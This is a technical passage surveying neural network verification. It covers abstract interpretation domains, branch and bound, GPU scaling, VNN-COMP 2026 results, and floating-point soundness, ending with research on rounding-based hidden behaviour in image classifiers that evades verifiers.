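The reduced product does better because tighter intervals improve the lines DeepPoly uses to bound later ReLUs. For example, the input to the first neuron of the fourth hidden layer is a sum of three ReLU outputs with positive weights, minus 4.10. Symbolic propagation keeps every ReLU output nonnegative, so its lower bound for this input is −4.10. DeepPoly's lower bound is −467.10, because its constraint y ≥ x allows negative ReLU outputs in earlier layers.

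With DeepPoly's own bounds of −467.10 and 950.38, its upper line for this ReLU is 0.67·x + 313.19. Replacing only the lower bound with −4.10 changes the line to about 0.996·x + 4.08. At x = 0, the neuron's upper bound falls from 313 to 4. This neuron has weight −4.56 in the output difference, so lowering its upper line raises the lower bound of the difference. Intersecting only the final intervals would not change the line, because it has already been computed by then.

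A smaller program shows the same effect. Let x lie between −1 and 2, and let

y ← max(0, x), p ← y, q ← 2 − y, r ← max(0, p), s ← max(0, q), v ← r + s.

The result v is always 2. Boxes bound it by [0, 4] and DeepPoly by [2, 3], so intersecting the final intervals gives [2, 3]. DeepPoly's own lower bound for p is −1, which makes the ReLU for r appear unstable. In a reduced product, DeepPoly gets the lower bound 0 for p from boxes, so it can use r = p, and back-substitution gives v = y + (2 − y) = 2.

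Unlike DeepPoly alone, the product can store 0 as the lower bound of y, because it represents only the points that satisfy the constraints of both domains.

Exchanging intervals usually improves the final bound but is not guaranteed to, because a tighter interval can make DeepPoly switch to a different lower line, which may give looser bounds at later statements.

### Getting tighter intervals from a solver

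Better intervals can also come from a solver. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) combines DeepZ with two kinds of solver in a tool called RefineZono. In the early layers, RefineZono bounds ReLU inputs by mixed-integer linear programming, which represents the two branches of each ReLU exactly. This becomes slow in deeper layers, so the tool switches to linear programs that relax each ReLU to a triangle. The abstract element is the intersection of a zonotope and a box, and the solvers tighten the box.

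The example network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its first output should exceed its second. In the second hidden layer, DeepZ bounds one ReLU input by [−1.5, 1]. The exact solver tightens this to [−1, 1], which reduces the area of DeepZ's parallelogram at that ReLU from 1.5 to 1. A linear program then tightens the bounds at the last layer.

| Analysis | Lower bound of the first output | Upper bound of the second output |
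|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | 1.65 | 3.6 |
| RefineZono | 3.25 | 3 |

Only RefineZono proves the property. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, it took 14 minutes to verify images that an earlier method based on mixed-integer programming had not finished verifying after several days.

### Splitting the input region

If several smaller regions together cover the input region, it is enough to prove the property on each of them. Smaller regions give tighter bounds, so splitting the input region can succeed where a single analysis of the whole region fails.

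The table shows the results for the example program when the analyser divides the input square into equal square cells and analyses each with boxes.

| Side of each cell | Number of cells | Worst lower bound of x13 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 0.5 |

The 64 cells prove that x13 is positive. The 16 cells don't, because a lower bound of 0 still allows x13 to be 0.

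An analyser can save work by splitting only the cells where the proof fails. The proof fails on the whole square. Among the four cells of side 1, it succeeds only on the one where both inputs are negative. Splitting the other three gives 12 cells of side 0.5, and the proof succeeds on nine of them. Splitting the remaining three gives 12 cells of side 0.25, and the proof succeeds on all of them. This takes 29 analyses, including the failed ones, instead of 64.

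Splitting the input region may never settle whether a property holds. For cells of side s, where s is at most 1, the worst lower bound on x13 is 1 − 2·s, which approaches the true minimum of 1 as s shrinks but never reaches it. Boxes can therefore prove x13 > 0.99 with small enough cells, but no finite number of these cells is enough to prove the true property x13 ≥ 1.

The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this kind of splitting suits networks with few inputs, or input regions that depend on few parameters.

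### Splitting an image rotation by angle

The DeepPoly rotation proof described earlier uses the fact that a rotation changes hundreds of pixels but depends on only one parameter, the angle. Singh and colleagues call their method a form of trace partitioning, a technique from ordinary program analysis that divides a program's executions into groups and analyses each group separately.

The rotation algorithm is itself a program. For each pixel of the new image, it finds the corresponding position in the old image and takes a weighted average of the nearby pixels. Singh and colleagues run interval analysis on this algorithm for a range of angles, which gives a box that contains all the rotated images. They then run DeepPoly on the network with that box as the input region.

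They divide the angles into batches, each with one box and one DeepPoly analysis. They can divide a batch further, run interval analysis on each part, and take the smallest box that contains all the results. The table shows their four attempts for angles from −45 to 65 degrees.

| Batches | Parts per batch | Time for the boxes | Time for DeepPoly | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | no |
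| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | yes |

The second attempt computes its box quite precisely, but the box still includes images that combine pixels from different rotations. The third attempt uses batches of half a degree, but interval analysis of the rotation algorithm still gives some pixels very wide ranges. The fourth attempt fixes both problems. It takes 66,000 interval analyses of the rotation algorithm but only 220 analyses of the network, each of which takes much longer.

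### Keeping sets of shapes

An analyser can also split on the sign of a ReLU's input. The ReLU is affine in each case, so it needs no approximation. The simplest method keeps the shapes from the two branches separate instead of joining them.

AI2 offers this option with any of its domains. The abstract element is then a set of shapes, such as zonotopes, that represents their union. Each unstable ReLU can double the number of shapes, so AI2 limits it to N. When a set exceeds N, AI2 repeatedly joins the two shapes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres. Gehr and colleagues call this domain a bounded powerset.

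The limit keeps the running time polynomial in N, but it also restricts how much splitting helps. After six unstable ReLUs, a set can already contain 2^6 = 64 zonotopes. With N = 64, AI2 may then have to join shapes at every further unstable ReLU. This may explain why, on the nine-layer MNIST network, AI2 proved hardly more properties with sets of up to 64 zonotopes than with single zonotopes. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 57 of 60 properties using the sets, while Reluplex proved three within an hour each.

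### Branch and bound

A bounded powerset splits at every unstable ReLU until it reaches its limit, whether or not the split helps to prove the property. Branch and bound splits only when a proof has failed. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents the standard algorithm, which needs a sound analyser and a rule for choosing ReLUs. In outline, it works as follows:

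1. Analyse the current case. If the bounds prove the property, the case is finished.
2. Otherwise, look for an input that violates the property. If the network's real output on some input in the region does so, stop, because the property is false.
3. If there is no such input to hand, choose an unstable ReLU and split the case in two. In one case the ReLU's input is at least 0, and in the other it is at most 0.
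4. Repeat for each new case. When every case is finished, the property holds.

As before, x13 equals x5 + x6 + 1 in the example program. DeepPoly's upper bound of 4 is too loose to prove that x13 always stays below 3.5. Branch and bound can prove it, starting with a split on the sign of x3.

- If x3 ≤ 0, then x5 = 0, and x13 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 2 ≤ 3. This case is finished.
- If x3 ≥ 0, then x5 = x3, and x13 ≤ x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 2 ≤ 4. This case needs another split, on the sign of x4.
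- If x3 ≥ 0 and x4 ≤ 0, then x6 = 0, and x13 = x3 + 1 ≤ 3.
- If x3 ≥ 0 and x4 ≥ 0, then x6 = x4, and x13 = x3 + x4 + 1 = 2·x1 + 1 ≤ 3.

Three finished cases therefore prove the claim, even though the program has 16 combinations of branches. They also give the exact maximum of x13 without any joint constraints.

### Termination and running time

Splitting on ReLUs can always end with a definite answer, unlike splitting the input region. Each split fixes the branch of one more ReLU, so a network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N cases in which every branch is fixed. *Learning to Split* (2025) explains that the network is a single affine function in each of these cases, so they are easy to decide.

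To decide a case, the analyser can minimise the property variable by linear programming, subject to the constraints from the input region and the chosen ReLU signs. If no input satisfies the constraints, the path never occurs. If the minimum is positive, the property holds in this case. Otherwise, the input that gives the minimum is a counterexample. This method requires exact arithmetic and an input region bounded by linear constraints.

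The analyser has to use the sign constraints in this last step, because back-substitution over the whole input region ignores them and may not settle the case. For example, if x3 ≤ 0 and x4 ≥ 0, then x13 = x1 − x2 + 1. Its minimum over the whole square is −1, but x4 ≥ 0 implies x1 − x2 ≥ 0, so x13 is at least 1 in this case.

The time can be exponential because each unfinished case splits into two. In practice, there are fewer cases because good bounds finish many of them before all their ReLUs have fixed branches, and because fixing one ReLU can tighten the intervals of later ones and make them stable. Shmuel and Katz note that verifiers recompute the bounds after each split for this second reason. The worst case is still exponential, as expected for an NP-complete problem. Singh and colleagues, who developed RefineZono, point out that refining an approximate analysis until it is complete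 can lose the speed that approximation was meant to provide.

Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, where dividing the input region into small cells can make many ReLUs stable at once. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) recommends splitting on neurons instead when there are many inputs, to avoid rapid growth in the number of cells.

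### Choosing the split

Splitting on a poorly chosen ReLU doubles the work without improving any bound. In the example program, suppose the first split is on the sign of x8 instead of x3. This makes x10 exact, but x10 cancels in x13, so the upper bound remains 4 in both cases. The analyser then has to split on x3 and x4 in each case, which gives six finished cases instead of three.

Trying every possible split and comparing the resulting bounds would take too long on a large network, so verifiers choose splits using heuristics, which usually work well but aren't guaranteed to. A bad choice affects the running time but not the soundness of the proof.

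For input regions, the simplest rule is to halve the input with the widest range. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that this takes little computation but ignores how strongly the network depends on each input. The BaBSB heuristic instead estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound. BaBSR does the same for ReLUs, scoring each neuron from its bounds and bias.

Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses the BaBSR scores to make a shortlist of ReLUs, simulates splitting each one, and uses the results to choose among them. FSB is the default branching rule in α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that extends α-CROWN. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes Marabou's rule. Marabou's solver temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU equations and measures the total violation. Marabou splits on the ReLU that it estimates affects this total most.

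After simulating splits, a verifier still needs a rule for comparing them. In the example program, a split on x3 gives upper bounds of 3 and 4, while a split on x8 gives 4 and 4. A rule based only on the worse of the two cases cannot distinguish these splits, because splitting on x3 improves the worse case only after a second split. A rule that also uses the better case selects x3. Lookahead over several splits could also find the difference, but each further level takes more time to simulate. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* treats FSB as lookahead with a single level.

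RefineZono makes a similar choice, because running the exact solver on every neuron would take too long. It ranks neurons by interval width and by the total size of their outgoing weights, adds the two ranks, and starts with the neurons that have the highest combined rank. A neuron with a wide interval has more uncertainty to remove, and one with large outgoing weights passes more of its uncertainty to the next layer.

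### Reusing proofs between cases

Splitting produces many similar cases, and analysing each from the beginning repeats work. An analyser can avoid some of this repetition by using a proof template, which is an abstract element at some layer from which it has already proved the property. If the abstract element for a new case lies inside the template at that layer, the property holds for that case too, and the analyser can skip the remaining layers.

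In the example program, suppose a template has x5 in [0, 0.9] and x6 in [0, 2]. Interval analysis of the remaining statements gives x10 the interval [0, 0.9], so x13 is at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which proves the property. For 49 of the 64 cells of side 0.25, the intervals for x5 and x6 lie inside this template, so the analyser can skip everything after x6.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied when this saves time. Their main application is attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. An analyser needs a separate box for each choice of pixels, and an MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels. Existing tools reduce the number of cases by proving robustness for larger sets of pixels, each covering many smaller ones, but tens of thousands of cases can remain for a single image.

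The possible saving depends on the layer. Suppose a network has L layers that each take equally long to analyse, and a fraction ρ of the cases lie inside a template at layer k. Reuse then saves a fraction

ρ·(L − k)/L

of the analysis time, minus the time for building the templates and comparing cases with them. With seven layers and ρ = 0.8, a template at layer 2 saves 57% before these deductions, while one at layer 6 saves only 11%.

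Early layers therefore offer the largest savings, but fewer cases match there. Das and colleagues attribute this to unstable ReLUs. A template must contain the interval of every case it covers, so a ReLU that is unstable in any of these cases is also unstable in the template. If different cases have different unstable ReLUs, all of them are unstable in the template, and its bounds may become too loose to prove the property.

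To measure this, they counted how many neurons were stable in a given share of the cases. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, six training methods, 100 images per network, and 1,000 random sets of 1 to 30 changed pixels per image. The first layer usually had few neurons that were stable across most cases, and few cases matched a template there. Both numbers were higher in later layers. Networks trained to be provably robust generally had more matches than others. But on CIFAR-10, the networks with ordinary or adversarial training had few matches in early layers despite having many shared stable neurons there, because the intervals differed too much.

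Earlier work had placed templates at fixed layers. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, tries 200 sample cases for each image and uses the formula above, with its deductions, to choose the layers and the number of templates. If no choice looks worthwhile, it uses no templates. The table shows some results with DeepZ on 750,000 cases per network. Speeds are relative to DeepZ without reuse, so a value below 1 is a slowdown.

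| Network | Cases matched, fixed layers | Cases matched, FastCert | Speed, fixed layers | Speed, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified training against patches, 4,500 neurons | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
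| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Across 48 combinations of network, domain and method of generating cases, FastCert was faster than fixed templates in 46, but only by a factor of 1.13 on average. On unsuitable networks, it helps mainly by avoiding most of the slowdown. Even the best result only halves the running time, a small reduction compared with the exponential growth that splitting can cause.

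The experiments cover only ten images per network, and each template applies to a single image. Das and colleagues left out networks produced by two recent certified training methods because DeepZ and boxes could prove too few cases on them. They did not test reuse with DeepPoly, which took about eight times as long as DeepZ on one network.

Templates let an incomplete analysis skip later layers, so they don't directly reduce the number of cases in branch and bound. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reduces that number by reusing conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU branches that an earlier search has ruled out. If no input in a region both follows a combination of branches and violates the property, the same is true of any smaller region inside it. A later search of the smaller region can therefore skip every case that contains the combination.

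## Cost and scale: which networks can be analysed

Splitting a problem into cases means running the same analysis many times, and even one run on a large network can take too long or need too much memory. The size of network a method can analyse therefore depends on how many operations it needs and how efficiently a computer performs them.

### Counting operations

An ordinary run of a network with n inputs and L layers of n neurons each takes L·n² multiplications, because every layer multiplies an n × n weight matrix by a vector. The ReLUs add only about n operations per layer, so the count omits them. Interval analysis doubles the count to 2·L·n².

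A zonotope with m noise symbols has m coefficients for each neuron, so analysing a network with L layers of n neurons takes about L·n²·m multiplications. In DeepZ, m starts at n and grows by one with every unstable ReLU. If all ReLUs are unstable, there are k·n symbols at layer k, and the total is n³·L(L + 1)/2 multiplications.

In a network with L layers of n variables each, back-substitution takes n² multiplications for each layer it goes back through, so one bound on one variable takes at most n²L. Bounding all nL variables takes O(n³L²) multiplications. The exact count for lower and upper bounds together is n³L(L − 1).

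| Method | L = 10, n = 100 | L = 20, n = 100 | L = 10, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0.1 million | 0.2 million | 0.4 million |
| Intervals | 0.2 million | 0.4 million | 0.8 million |
| Zonotopes, all ReLUs unstable | 55 million | 210 million | 440 million |
| Back-substitution | 90 million | 380 million | 720 million |

Doubling the width multiplies the work for back-substitution by eight, but the work for intervals only by four.

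Bounding one output takes about as many multiplications as running the network once. Most of the work goes into bounding the hidden neurons. The CROWN-IBP variant uses interval analysis for the hidden neurons and back-substitutes only from the output. It needs about 1.1 million multiplications to bound nine comparisons between class scores in the smallest network above. Its bounds are looser because interval analysis gives wider intervals for the hidden neurons, which loosen the lines that bound each ReLU.

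### Doing the same analysis faster

Efficient implementations bound all the neurons of a layer together. Luna, the C++ analyser by LeCates and Wu, keeps the linear expressions in a matrix A, with one row per neuron, and their constants in a vector β. To go back through an affine layer with weights W and biases b, Luna adds A·b to β and then replaces A with A·W. To go back through a ReLU layer, it uses the sign of each coefficient in A to choose the ReLU's lower or upper bounding line. It adds the coefficient times the line's constant to β, then multiplies the coefficient by the line's slope.

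In the example program, the lower bounds of x7 and x8 start from the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) over x5 and x6. Only the coefficient −1 uses an upper line, which has slope 0.5 and constant 1. The rows become (0, 0) and (0, −0.5), and β becomes (0, −1). Multiplying the rows by W gives (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5) over x1 and x2, so the lower bounds are 0 and −2, as before.

Matrix multiplication suits graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of multiplications at once. The Python library auto_LiRPA runs these analyses on GPUs, and LeCates and Wu note that the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use it to compute their bounds. LeCates and Wu also found that Luna's bounds were comparable to or tighter than auto_LiRPA's on the benchmarks Luna supports, and that Luna ran faster overall.

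An analyser can also skip back-substitution where it would make no difference. If intervals already show that a ReLU is stable, tighter bounds on its input would not change its transformer. Intervals are also exact for the first layer when the input region is a box. In the example program, intervals are exact for x3 and x4 and show that x7 is never negative, so only x8 and the property variable x13 need back-substitution. An analyser can also check for stability partway through a back-substitution by putting intervals into the current expression, and stop if they determine the sign.

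Serre, Müller and colleagues, in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, use this idea in GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly. They report that it is as precise as DeepPoly and significantly faster on most networks, but no faster on networks with PGD training, a common form of adversarial training. Later measurements by Singh and colleagues on a ResNet18, a residual network with 558,080 neurons, show how much training can matter. With DiffAI training, this shortcut reduced the time per image from 8.0 to 0.15 seconds. With PGD training, it reduced the time only from 8.4 to 5.0 seconds, even though the radius was 25 times smaller, presumably because intervals proved far fewer ReLUs stable.

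The many zero weights in convolutional layers also save work, but the saving shrinks with each layer of back-substitution. With 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, going back through j layers gives a window of (2j + 1) × (2j + 1) pixels. After five layers, a neuron depends on at most 121 of the 1,024 positions in a 32 × 32 image, so most coefficients are zero. After 16 layers, the window of a neuron near the centre covers the whole image, and the saving disappears.

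### From rules for one neuron to programs for whole layers

Researchers usually define an abstract transformer for one neuron, but fast code has to process whole layers. Libraries such as auto_LiRPA contain hand-written layer-level code for a fixed set of analyses. ConstraintFlow, a language for describing analyses one neuron at a time, expresses DeepPoly in about 20 lines. Neuton, by Singh and colleagues, translates such descriptions into programs that operate on tensors.

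The translation must supply details missing from the description. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the slopes for the two ReLUs are 0.5 and 1. Each column belongs to one ReLU, so the correct step is to multiply each column by its slope, which gives (0.5, 2) and (1.5, 4). Multiplying each row by a slope instead gives (0.5, 1) and (3, 4), which would produce wrong bounds without an error message. Neuton avoids such mistakes by tracking the shape of each expression for one neuron and how to repeat it for a whole layer.

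Most entries in these tensors are zero or repeat other entries, so Neuton divides the tensors into blocks that match the network's layers and stores each block compactly. For a layer of ReLUs it stores only the diagonal of slopes, and for a convolution it stores the filter once. Without this format and Neuton's other optimisations, the programs were 30 times slower on average and failed on many networks that Neuton otherwise handles.

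### Scepter: one program for each architecture

A Neuton program works for any architecture, so on every run it must determine again which blocks to multiply and how to store the result. The main processor does this between GPU operations, and the GPU often has to wait. In November 2026, Singh and colleagues presented Scepter, which determines the blocks and storage once for each architecture.

This is possible because the pattern of the coefficients depends on the architecture, not on the weights or the input region. One of their examples has seven inputs in a row, a convolution of width 3 with five outputs, a ReLU layer, and another convolution of width 3 with three outputs. Back-substitution from the outputs starts with three shared weights. The ReLU slopes differ between positions, so the next matrix has nine separate values. Back-substitution through the first convolution then makes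 each output depend on five inputs, which gives 15 values.

Scepter specialises the analysis program to one network architecture, and the specialised program can analyse any weights and input regions for that architecture. The usual back-substitution loop doesn't quite fit this plan because it replaces only variables with nonzero coefficients. Scepter instead follows the network's connections and replaces every variable they lead to. Replacing a variable whose coefficient is zero doesn't change the expression. Singh and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, the specialised program gives the same bounds as the general one.

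Scepter can also bound the neurons of a layer in groups, since the rows of A do not depend on each other. After each group it keeps the bounds and frees the memory used for the coefficients.

Singh and colleagues tested eight abstract interpreters on 44 networks and compared the Scepter system with Neuton, auto_LiRPA, GPUPoly, Luna, IVAN and ERAN. They used a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and limited each run to 1,000 seconds. The table gives Scepter's time per image for four of the interpreters.

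| Network | Neurons | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,610 | 0.03 ms | 0.05 ms | 0.12 ms | 0.21 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,080 | 79 ms | 86 ms | 20.7 s | 8.0 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 967,680 | 117 ms | 132 ms | not completed | 45 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 2,940,928 | 129 ms | 156 ms | not completed | 190 s |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 13,555,712 | 2.4 s | 2.4 s | not completed | 909 s |

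No other implementation of DeepPoly completed ResNet50 or VGG-16. The largest network any of them completed was ResNet34, which has about 968,000 neurons and took GPUPoly 492 seconds. DeepPoly took seven times as long as interval analysis on the small MNIST network, but almost 1,500 times as long on ResNet50.

On average, Scepter ran DeepPoly 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA did. It was 8.5 times as fast on networks with fewer than 10,000 neurons, but only about twice as fast on those with 100,000 to a million. The speedup would shrink like this if most of the time on large networks went to arithmetic, which specialisation doesn't remove.

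### Completing an analysis and proving a property

An analysis can finish but return bounds too loose to prove anything. The results for ResNet50 and VGG-16 show that DeepPoly finished within the time limit, but they don't include the share of robustness properties it proved. The input regions were also tiny, with a radius of 0.00004 for ResNet50 and 0.000075 for VGG-16, while one brightness step of a pixel is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

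In a separate experiment that did count proofs, Singh and colleagues used input splitting on 80 properties of a small network that controls a simulated drone, with a limit of 25 seconds per property. With Scepter computing DeepPoly's bounds, the procedure settled all 80 within 19 seconds each. With auto_LiRPA, it settled only 12. Scepter analysed a median of 6.27 million subregions per second, about five times as many as auto_LiRPA. On 36 problems from another set of control tasks, however, Scepter solved 33 and auto_LiRPA solved 32.

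These comparisons hold the splitting method fixed, so they don't show that other verifiers can't settle the 68 properties. In this year's VNN-COMP, α,β-CROWN also settled all 80 even though it too uses auto_LiRPA, so a better search method can make up for slower bounds.

Singh and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN ran out of time on VGG-16 in their test, but in the competition it proved all 18 VGG-16 properties. The competition allowed an average of 20 minutes per property, and some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change, which makes them much weaker than robustness to changes in all 150,528 input values.

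### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

VNN-COMP gives each tool a set of networks and properties, with a time limit for each problem. A tool earns points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses many more for a wrong answer. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, lists α,β-CROWN as the winner of every competition from 2021 to 2025.

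α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT, which relies on zonotopes, came third with 2,679.

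SuperSimple, an intentionally simple entry, indicates roughly how much linear bounds can prove without splitting. It searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. The table compares its proofs with the winner's results.

| Benchmark | Parameters (largest network) | Average time limit | Problems | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted by α,β-CROWN | Proved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
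| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 54 |
| Malware classification | 1.5 million | 100 s | 150 | 121 | 29 | 120 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple proved 544 properties in total, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. This probably understates what bounds can prove on typical images, because the designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks had removed the properties that CROWN proves easily, and SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

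Small networks can also be hard to analyse. A new benchmark uses six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, all far smaller than VGG-16. Before the competition, the benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of these networks, and it failed to settle 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each. The benchmark includes 60 of the properties, chosen to favour difficult ones. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of these 60, more than any other tool.

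Two of these networks were trained on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 2/255 and differ only in width. The wider one had higher ordinary accuracy (85.37% against 83.54%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28% against 66.04%). The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the wider network's properties and 6.58% of the narrower one's, so some of the difference in certified accuracy may reflect the verifier's limits rather than a difference in robustness.

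### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, need more than affine and ReLU assignments. Their attention layers multiply computed values together and apply softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Both operations need their own linear bounds. If x and y are between 0 and 1, the best linear bounds on x·y range from 0 to 0.5 at x = y = 0.5, where the true value is 0.25. This imprecision occurs even if every ReLU is stable.

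Tools such as auto_LiRPA and PyRAT support transformers, but the competition's image-classifying transformers are very small. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make verification easier. The benchmark has 200 properties, which allow each pixel to change by 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 189 of the 272 properties in this benchmark and another for a small object-detection network. Only 72 of the 272 concern object detection, so it proved at least 117 of the 200 about transformers.

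Verifiers can handle larger networks if only a few inputs vary. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of image generators, some with transformer layers, that have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the benchmark's 21 problems.

A language model is much harder to analyse because each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt adds thousands of values to every layer. At 4,096 values per token, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about four million values per layer. A full matrix of coefficients between two such layers would have about 17 trillion entries and need 67 terabytes at four bytes each. That is more than 800 times the memory of the GPU in Scepter's experiments. Processing the matrix in groups of rows would reduce the memory needed, but not the amount of computation.

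In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, the proof covers a small text classifier but not the language model that supplies its input. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. The classifier, which has 128 ReLUs, then predicts, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the designers generated variations with the same meaning and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 properties and refuting 662. A proof covers every point in the box, but another rewording of the same sentence could produce a point outside it.

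## Where the guarantee can fail: rounding, wrong transformers and faulty code

The proofs described so far assume that networks compute with real numbers. Such a proof guarantees the behaviour of a deployed network only if rounding does not change the result, every abstract transformer is sound, and the analyser's code works as intended. These conditions can fail independently, and each needs its own remedy.

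### Floating-point sums depend on their order

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three decimal digits. It then rounds 1001 to 1000, so

(1000 + 1) − 1000 = 0, but (1000 − 1000) + 1 = 1.

The same thing happens in the binary arithmetic of real processors, but with larger numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity give the example 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 in double precision (64 bits per number). Just above 2^53, double precision can represent only even whole numbers, so the 1 can disappear if the machine adds it to 2^53 first. In single precision (32 bits), this already happens at 2^24, or about 17 million.

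An affine assignment is often a long sum. The order in which a machine adds the terms depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the machine processes together. *TAO* (2025) lists further causes of variation, such as merging several operations into one and changes in scheduling. The same network can therefore return slightly different outputs on different machines, or even in two runs on the same machine.

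Rounding can break the guarantee in two ways. The analyser rounds when it computes bounds, so its bounds can be slightly too tight even for an ideal network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network also rounds when it runs, so its output can fall outside bounds that are correct for the ideal network, even if the analyser computed those bounds without rounding.

### Rounding in the analyser

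An unstable ReLU whose input lies between −5 and 1 has the upper line x/6 + 5/6. Rounding the coefficients to the nearest three-digit numbers gives 0.167·x + 0.833. At x = −5, the rounded line has the value −0.002, so it excludes the ReLU's actual output of 0.

The usual remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For a coefficient, the safe direction depends on the sign of the variable it multiplies. DeepPoly therefore stores an interval for each coefficient, using interval arithmetic from a 2004 paper by Miné. In the example, the upper bound becomes

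[0.166, 0.167]·x + [0.833, 0.834],

and the analyser uses the largest value this expression can take. At x = −5 that value is 0.004, which is safely above 0.

Back-substitution uses the sign of a variable's coefficient to choose between the variable's lower and upper linear bounds, but an interval coefficient such as [−0.001, 0.002] has no definite sign. Singh and colleagues then use the variable's numeric interval instead. If the variable lies between −2 and 2, its product with this coefficient is at least −0.004, so −0.004 is added to the lower bound. This discards the variable's relation to earlier ones, but loses little precision when the coefficient is close to 0.

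For sigmoid and tanh, rounding can make the upper bounding line cross the curve before the end of the input interval. Singh and colleagues found that this often happens when the input region is small. DeepPoly detects these cases and uses constant bounds instead. Singh and colleagues also note that Fast-Lin and Reluplex are unsound in floating-point arithmetic.

DeepZ and DeepPoly are both part of ERAN, an analyser from ETH Zurich. ETH Zurich describes it in the documentation as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the solver that RefineZono and RefinePoly use for linear and mixed-integer programs. RefinePoly combines DeepPoly with such a solver and joint bounds on several ReLUs. Such solvers typically accept small violations of the constraints, so the minimum they return can be slightly wrong.

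An analyser need not rely on the minimum that a linear programming solver reports. Any choice of penalties gives a valid lower bound, as explained in the discussion of the single-neuron barrier, so the analyser can take the solver's penalties and recompute the bound itself with outward rounding. If the penalties are slightly off, the bound becomes a little looser but stays sound.

Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can exploit a solver's numerical errors. They built a network with hidden behaviour that a supposedly complete verifier failed to detect. When Szász and colleagues repeated this attack, it worked against MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use an optimisation solver. It failed against DeepZ, DeepPoly and the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN, which compute their bounds by propagation.

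### Rounding in the network

In 2021, Jia and Rinard found inputs that a network misclassified even though a verifier had proved the network robust at those inputs. Szász and colleagues say this attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different numerical precision. Their own attacks can also exploit the order in which numbers are added.

One of them uses a neuron that adds 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53. The exact sum is 512. A machine that adds from left to right in double precision also gets 512, because it can represent 2^53 + 512 exactly. A machine that starts with 2^53 rounds away each 1 it adds and ends with 0. Interval analysis with outward rounding, working from left to right, returns [512, 512]. This is correct for the ideal network but excludes the 0 that the second machine computes.

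An attacker can connect such a detector to the rest of a network so that the network behaves normally when the detector gives one result and changes its classifications when it gives the other. Szász and colleagues did this with an MNIST classifier trained for robustness. It classified 98.11% of test images correctly in its normal state and 0.11% when the hidden behaviour was active.

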